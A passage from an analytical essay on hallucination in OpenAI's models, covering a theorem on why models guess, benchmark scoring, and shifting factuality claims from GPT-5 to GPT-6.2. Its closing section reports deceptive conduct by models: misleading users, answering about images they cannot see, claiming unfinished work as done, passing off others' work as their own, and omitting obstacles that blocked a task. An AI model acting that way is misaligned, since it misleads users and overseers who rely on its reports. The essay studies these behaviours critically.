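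The first half of the argument rests on their theorem that a model makes at least about twice as many errors in writing statements as in classifying them. To state it exactly, imagine that the model sorts a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random false ones. Let |*E*| be the number of plausible false statements, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

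err ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*,

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the pile is built. The false statements share half of it equally, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile. The model mistakes a false statement for a true one only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is twice as much. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its sorting error rate. A model can also mistake true statements for false ones by giving them too little probability. But a calibrated model gives low-rated statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The valid statements are few and each low-rated one has little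 probability, so most of that total goes to false ones.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*| / |*E*| is only about half a percent. No pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones. If the training text doesn't contain the date, sorting valid answers from wrong ones is close to a coin toss, and the minimum error rate for generated answers approaches 100%.

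The researchers use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how common such gaps are from the facts that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the birthdays that appear only once in the text indicate how many birthdays it leaves out. The researchers also describe a learning method whose error rate is close to this minimum, so the true minimum can't be much higher.

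Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting single letters hard. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one D. Reasoning helps with this question because the answer can be worked out from the question itself, which isn't true when the question asks for someone's birthday.

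Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text, and later training can make a model imitate it less closely.

### How marking rewards a guess

The second half of the argument is about why hallucinations persist after later training. When a benchmark scores only accuracy, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it, even a guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a non-answer could get 3 or 4, while a helpful reply with some hallucinations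 could get 5 or 6.

They propose to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. An instruction might tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. Suppose a model is 60% sure who won an award in 2010. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 and answering earns 0.2 points on average. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 and the same answer loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline. (The September paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the version published in Nature in April 2026.)

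The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty is hidden, the marking scheme determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. Stating it lets a single model do best under every scheme, by guessing when told to guess and declining to answer when told that errors are heavily penalized.

### What happened when the researchers tried it

In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on the two small models with default settings through an outside service, so the scores differ from the system card's.

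| Model and instruction | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so declining had been the better choice on nearly all of those questions. Even so, guessing raised its plain accuracy. Without the instruction, o4-mini appears more knowledgeable than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini gets slightly more questions right when both have to guess.

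The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four large models, including GPT-5. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Without the check, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and about 44% wrong. With it, GPT-5 got 42% right and only about 14% wrong. The check lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the check raises GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 per hundred questions.

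Most of that incentive comes from the penalty, whether or not the model is told about it. Stating the rule also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score without the check from 5 to 18. The researchers report that the check also raises scores under plain accuracy once the rule is stated, but GPT-5 gained only one point, and they used a different procedure for that test, in which the model had to pick the better of its two answers and could not decline.

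Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Objections and replies

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, questions whether models that decline more are following the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 short questions. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. But with this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions declined by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

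Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. A model should give an answer with a 70% chance of being right when the threshold is 50%, and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04.

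The large models in the Nature paper responded better than this, so Moon's result may not apply to GPT-5. But the result does show that a high rate of non-answers isn't enough evidence that a model is weighing the risks. A defender of the proposal can reply that it concerns marking, and that a model that ignored the threshold would rightly get a low score. But developers may find that score hard to improve. When Moon trained one of the models on examples with stated thresholds, it didn't consistently apply thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

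The incentive to guess depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a model with no relevant information gains by guessing. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. On an open question such as SimpleQA's, a blind guess is almost never right, so the model needs some information to gain by guessing. GPT-5-mini gained only about 6 points by guessing on nearly every question. That is a weak incentive, although a few points can decide which model leads a ranking.

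The same paper also blames reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, which may have contributed to o3's guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested adding a reward for "I don't know" to this kind of training. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that training rewards affect guessing, but weaker evidence about the effect of public leaderboards, which influence a model only through its developers' choices.

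GPT-5 thinking-mini doesn't fit the leaderboard explanation well. OpenAI released it before any major benchmark had changed its marking, even though it declines to answer half of SimpleQA's questions and scores lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Accuracy rankings may discourage caution, but they evidently don't stop developers from releasing cautious models.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be, so a test that doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers is closer to real use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and counts a small slip the same as a dangerous error.

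### A benchmark that now discourages declining

The research institute Epoch AI now states the rules explicitly in its version of a well-known test, SimpleQA Verified, to get more guesses. The test is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that Haas and colleagues made from SimpleQA. Since August 27, 2026, Epoch's version has included an instruction that calls the test a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Epoch chose the wording after trying nine candidates on 12 models.

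The instruction was meant to make the models' scores comparable. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their accuracy scores partly reflected how cautious they were. With it, the average share of non-answers fell from 15% to under 1%. This is the zero-penalty case of the Nature proposal and a fair way to compare knowledge. But Epoch reports only the share of correct answers, and when a model answers everything, its hallucination rate is 100% minus its accuracy. These scores therefore can't show whether a newer OpenAI model has become better at declining.

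### AA-Omniscience counts the guesses

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to measure both. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. The models answer without web access.

Jackson and colleagues report a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They call the guessing rate the hallucination rate. The table's hallucination rates over all questions are calculated, as are all its net scores except Claude 4.1 Opus's. That score is published, and the model's guessing rate is calculated from it. The GPT-5.5 figures come from the website Live in the Future.

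| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |

On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones despite its high accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right but had a higher net score because it declined to answer much more often. GPT-5's guessing rate was 81%, not far below the 89% for GPT-5 thinking on SimpleQA, even though models are explicitly told to be cautious on AA-Omniscience. The two tests use different questions, so the instruction's effect is hard to isolate, but it clearly did not make GPT-5 cautious.

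Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would get a net score of zero and rank fourth out of the 36 models tested. The top three were Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked GPT-5.1, then a week old, second. OpenAI's score had therefore risen from clearly negative to slightly positive in about three months.

GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly, 12 percentage points fewer than GPT-5. Its 86% is a guessing rate, not the share of its answers that were wrong. That rate was higher than GPT-5's, so the whole improvement came from greater knowledge. GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4o's PersonQA results in the same way.

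GPT-6 Astra seems to have broken this pattern. In early September 2026, it led the ranking with a net score of 44, according to the results page that Jackson and colleagues' company maintains. Claude models had the three highest accuracies, from 65% to 67%, so Astra's was no higher than about 65%. Given its net score, it got at most about 22% of the questions wrong, so its guessing rate was no higher than about 64%. It therefore declined a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer than either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

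In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from its benchmark that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new version with a net score of 54, followed by two Claude models with 48 and 46. At the start of November, no OpenAI model was in the top three for net score, accuracy or low guessing rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%.

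## From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2: later claims and changing tests

OpenAI published no hallucination rate when it released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025. In the launch post, *GPT-5.1* (2025), OpenAI promised more accurate answers from the fast model but cited math and coding scores as evidence. The safety report, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), has no section on hallucinations, although the addendum on GPT-5's October update had still included SimpleQA. OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the GPT-5.1 models scored higher on factuality than GPT-5, but she gave no figure.

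OpenAI resumed giving figures with GPT-5.2. The table lists its claims up to GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model from May 2026. All the figures are relative reductions, except possibly GPT-5.5's 23%.

| Model | Claim | Prompts | Browsing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No figure at launch | | | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Replies with errors 30% less common | ChatGPT conversations | On | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
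| GPT-5.3 Instant | Hallucination rate down 26.8% (browsing on) and 19.7% (off) | Medicine, law, finance and similar | Both | "Prior models" |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Hallucinations down 22.5% (on) and 9.6% (off) | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Both | "Prior models" |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claims 33% less likely to be false, replies 18% less likely to contain errors | User-flagged | Not specified in the claim | GPT-5.2 |
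| GPT-5.5 | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct", replies with an error 3% less common | User-flagged | Not specified in the claim | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims | Medicine, law, finance and similar | Not specified in the claim | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | User-flagged | Not specified in the claim | GPT-5.3 Instant |

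### GPT-5.2 and the missing GPT-5.1 result

The 30% figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking comes from OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), which gives the underlying scores in an appendix. With web search on, 93.9% of GPT-5.2's replies had no errors, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1. The share with errors therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, or 2.7 percentage points. With search off, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of about 6%. The 30% figure is more relevant to most ChatGPT users, but a company that builds on the model without giving it a search tool should expect a reduction closer to 6%.

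OpenAI's safety report, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), also compares GPT-5.2 with the original GPT-5, but it shows the rates in charts, so the numbers below come from two secondary reports. AIgazine reports the rates with browsing on, and the blog techboyis (2025) reports them with browsing apparently off.

| Model | Claim-level rate, browsing on | Response-level rate, browsing on | Response-level rate, browsing off |
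|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

Both response-level rates for GPT-5.1 match the launch post exactly, which is good evidence that the secondary reports copied the charts correctly. The match also suggests that OpenAI again left the word "major" out of its launch post, so the 91.2% of answers "without errors" may include many with minor errors.

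GPT-5.2's rates are slightly higher in the launch post (6.1% and 12.0%) than in the card. OpenAI ran the models at maximum reasoning effort for the post, which for GPT-5.2 was a new, higher setting. If the card used a lower setting, the extra reasoning did not reduce errors. The difference could also be noise.

With browsing on, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 thinking on both measures. Its response-level rate was 1.5 points higher, a gap that would exceed the margin of error only if each model gave about 2,500 replies or more. AIgazine mentions thousands of prompts, so the rise is probably real. With browsing off, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 by 4.1 points, and about 600 replies per model would be enough for that gap to exceed the margin of error.

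Simo's statement could still be correct. Simo attributed the higher factuality to OpenAI's training the new chat models with the same methods as its reasoning models. That would be a bigger change for the fast model than for GPT-5.1 Thinking, whose predecessor was already a reasoning model. OpenAI published no comparison of the two fast models that would confirm or refute the statement.

Longer replies may explain some of GPT-5.1's response-level errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's replies on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, averaged 4,222 characters, 45% more than GPT-5's. If its replies to ordinary prompts were also longer, each was more likely to contain a mistake. But length would not explain why the share of wrong claims also rose, from 1.1% to 1.5%.

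Using GPT-5.1 as the baseline made GPT-5.2's improvement look larger. In the card's figures, the response-level rate fell by 3.0 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but half of that drop reversed the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The relative reduction is 34% when measured from GPT-5.1 and 21% when measured from GPT-5. Something similar happened with o3, on a much larger scale. OpenAI was more modest in the card than in the launch post, describing GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors.

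### How the test of ordinary conversations changed

In August 2025, OpenAI had reported very different rates for GPT-5 thinking, also with browsing on and using prompts it described in the same way. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, gives a claim-level rate of 4.5% and a response-level rate of 4.8%. By December, the claim-level rate had fallen to 1.1%, while the response-level rate had risen to 7.3%.

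OpenAI may have updated GPT-5 thinking since August, but that is unlikely to explain rates moving this far in opposite directions. In August, GPT-5 thinking made an estimated 7.5 claims per reply. At that length, a claim-level rate of 1.1% would mean about 8 wrong claims per hundred replies, yet 7.3 per hundred replies contained a major error. Nearly every wrong claim would have to be a major error and the only error in its reply. In August, there were about seven wrong claims for each reply with a major error.

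If that August ratio still held in December, a hundred replies would contain about 52 wrong claims. For those to be 1.1% of all claims, the average reply would need about 47 claims, six times as many as before. The grader probably now splits each reply into many more claims, since GPT-5 thinking surely did not start writing replies six times as long. Most of the additional claims would be simple and true, which would lower the claim-level rate, and a grader that checks more of each reply would also find major errors that it used to miss. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.2 launch post that most responses contain many claims.

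Other changes could have contributed. OpenAI may have drawn new prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, where people's questions had presumably shifted since the summer, or loosened its definition of a major error. OpenAI announced none of these changes in the card. The August and December rates are therefore not comparable. Comparing GPT-5 thinking's August claim-level rate of 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would suggest that hallucinations had fallen by 82%, but the December test, which measured both models in the same way, showed a reduction of 27%.

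The December card added a breakdown by subject, which the August results lacked. A language model picked out prompts on five topics: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% on each. That is reassuring about law and tax, but the rate appears to be per claim. If errors were independent, a legal answer with 40 claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, would still contain at least one error more than a quarter of the time.

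The card's hallucination section covers only ordinary conversations and no longer includes SimpleQA, LongFact or FActScore. OpenAI reports overall HealthBench scores but not the separate hallucination rate it gave for GPT-5.

### Prompts that users had flagged

In March 2026, OpenAI shifted its claims to prompts where errors are more common or more harmful. *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) reports results on two internal tests. One covers higher-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The other uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. On both tests, the improvement was larger with web access.

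OpenAI gave no starting rates and did not specify whether it counted claims or replies. It named the baseline only as "prior models", presumably meaning GPT-5.2 Instant, which the post uses in all its examples. OpenAI's accompanying *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section, but it shows the model scoring slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on the medical benchmark HealthBench, 54.1% against 55.4%. The lower score does not contradict the reported reduction in hallucinations, because HealthBench's criteria catch few factual errors.

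One of the launch post's examples shows why it matters whether a test counts false claims or failed responses. Asked about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Instant's answer stale, but it was also false. Much of what the model then wrote about Soto could be true, so a grader checking each claim might find only one or two errors, even though the reply is useless to the person who asked. A response-level measure would count the whole reply as a failure.

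GPT-5.4 Thinking followed two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section either, so the claim appears in the launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, where OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its "most factual model yet" based on results from user-flagged prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quoted the full sentence, including the kind of prompt and the baseline, which many reports on earlier launches had left out.

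OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its replies were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The reductions can differ this way when replies often contain several errors, because removing one of three errors doesn't make a reply correct. If errors were independent and both models made the same number of claims, the two figures would imply that about 79% of GPT-5.2's replies to these prompts contained an error, and about 65% of GPT-5.4's. If errors were rare, GPT-5.4 must instead have made about 22% more claims per reply. Both effects may have contributed, but OpenAI's claim doesn't include the error rates needed to tell.

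OpenAI put a hallucination section back into the system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It warned that the flagged conversations are especially prone to hallucination and do not represent ordinary use. It reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that its replies contained an error 3% less often. OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be *false*, as it had said of GPT-5.4. Taken literally, the wording means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. If 80% were correct, the figure for GPT-5.5 would be 98%, and false claims would have fallen by 92%, which is very hard to reconcile with a drop of only 3% in replies containing an error.

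OpenAI attributes the difference between 23% and 3% to GPT-5.5 making more claims per reply. On the reading above, and again assuming errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would need to make between a fifth and a quarter more claims per reply to explain the difference. Its replies would then contain almost as many false claims as GPT-5.4's, along with more true ones. That would help someone who wants a fuller answer but barely help someone who needs a reply free of errors.

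Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI corrects its HealthBench scores for answer length, since longer answers have more chances to meet the doctors' criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 before this correction and 6.8 points lower after it. OpenAI describes no similar correction for response-level hallucination rates, which longer answers increase.

The largest reductions came with the next fast model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the higher-stakes prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also uses GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline, because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. But the 52.5% figure compares the number of hallucinated claims, which also falls when replies get shorter, and OpenAI advertised "tighter answers" in the same post. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 20% fewer claims altogether,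 its claim-level rate would be 41% lower, which would still be a larger reduction than OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Why the reductions cannot be multiplied

These claims can't be reliably combined into one total because the tests changed. Replies with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2, then 18% less common with GPT-5.4 and 3% less common with GPT-5.5. Multiplying what remains after each step gives 0.70 × 0.82 × 0.97 = 0.56, which would be a 44% reduction since GPT-5.1. Including the 78% reduction from o3 to GPT-5 thinking would bring the total to 88%.

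The multiplication is valid only if each model in the middle has the same error rate in both comparisons. For three models A, B and C with error rates *r*,

*r*(C) / *r*(A) = [*r*(B) / *r*(A)] × [*r*(C) / *r*(B)],

because *r*(B) cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the two launches measured B in different ways. GPT-5 thinking's response-level rate was 4.8% in August and 7.3% in December, so chaining the two results would give GPT-5.2 a rate of 3.8% on the August scale. Nobody ever measured that rate, and there is no reason to expect that GPT-5.2 would have achieved it.

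The prompts also changed between steps. GPT-5.2's 30% reduction was measured on ordinary conversations and GPT-5.4's 18% on flagged ones. A model can improve a lot on one kind of prompt and little on the other, just as GPT-5.2 improved by 30% with search and 6% without. The chain of comparisons from o3 also goes from o3 to GPT-5 and then from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, so it omits the rise from 7.3% to 8.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

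Flagged prompts add a bias that could build up from launch to launch, because prompts on which an older model failed tend to favor its successor, as with GPT-4's tests in 2023. Suppose OpenAI released five models in a row, each no better than the one before, but each appeared to make 20% fewer errors because new prompts made the previous model look worse. Together, the five claims would imply a 67% reduction in errors.

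The real bias is presumably much smaller. OpenAI describes the flagged conversations as coming from users of its "prior models", without naming them. If most of the flags concerned models older than GPT-5.4, selecting these prompts would disadvantage GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about equally. GPT-5.5's replies with errors fell by only 3%, which also suggests that the prompts did not guarantee a large gain. To measure the total improvement, OpenAI would have to run all the models on one fixed set of prompts with one grader. It did this for three models in the December 2025 card, but in the two later claims for reasoning models it names only the immediate predecessor.

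### From wrong facts to honesty about work

As its models took on longer tasks, OpenAI reported more on whether they describe their own work truthfully. It introduced most of these deception tests with GPT-5. The next table compares GPT-5 thinking's results from August 2025 with those OpenAI published in December for the next two models. The tests may have changed in between.

| Deception rate | GPT-5 thinking (August) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
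|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | about 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception before | not reported | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing images, strict answer format | 9% (no split by format) | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, looser format | | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In real conversations, GPT-5.1 Thinking misled users far more often than GPT-5 thinking had. GPT-5.2's rate was 1.6%, which OpenAI calls significantly lower than GPT-5.1's but only slightly lower than GPT-5's. These rates partly measure hallucination, because OpenAI's categories of deception include invented facts and citations, as well as final answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning. They also include false accounts of tool use and false claims to be working in the background.

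OpenAI has not fully explained the 7.7%. Its GPT-5.4 card lists two behaviors that the company's research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Either may have contributed to the figure.

The missing-image test measures how often a model answers a question about a chart it can't see instead of admitting that the image is missing. The rate fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 thinking, but four months later GPT-5.2's rate was 88.8% when the prompt demanded a strict format and 54% when the format was looser. OpenAI attributes part of this increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed even though they left no way to say that the image was missing. That could explain the gap between GPT-5.2's two rates, but not why it also answered more often than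 GPT-5.1 with the looser format, or why the strict format made no difference to GPT-5.1.

OpenAI is less concerned about the rise on programming tasks. Some of these tasks did not match the code the model had to work on, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely report success.

From GPT-5.4 on, OpenAI also estimated deception rates before release by replaying past conversations. It took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labelled the result. Some of GPT-5.5's rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others were lower, and fabricated facts appeared to increase. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, and this may have affected the two models differently. A labeller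 could easily mistake a true detail for an invented one if the passage it came from had been blanked out. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates also differed from those for the original replies, so the method is not precise enough to confirm or rule out a small increase.

In a similar exercise on OpenAI's internal programming work, GPT-5.5 more often acted as if existing work were its own. OpenAI said nearly all the problems found there were of low severity. For GPT-5.6, the company reported on concealed uncertainty and on misreported completion, in which a model presents unfinished work as done.

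OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a subtler failure. In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, although they scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five spreadsheets and one is missing. If the model summarizes the other four without mentioning the fifth, a claim-by-claim check might find no false statements, but the user would wrongly believe that the summary was complete. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Developers who use the models outside Codex would need to add similar instructions themselves.
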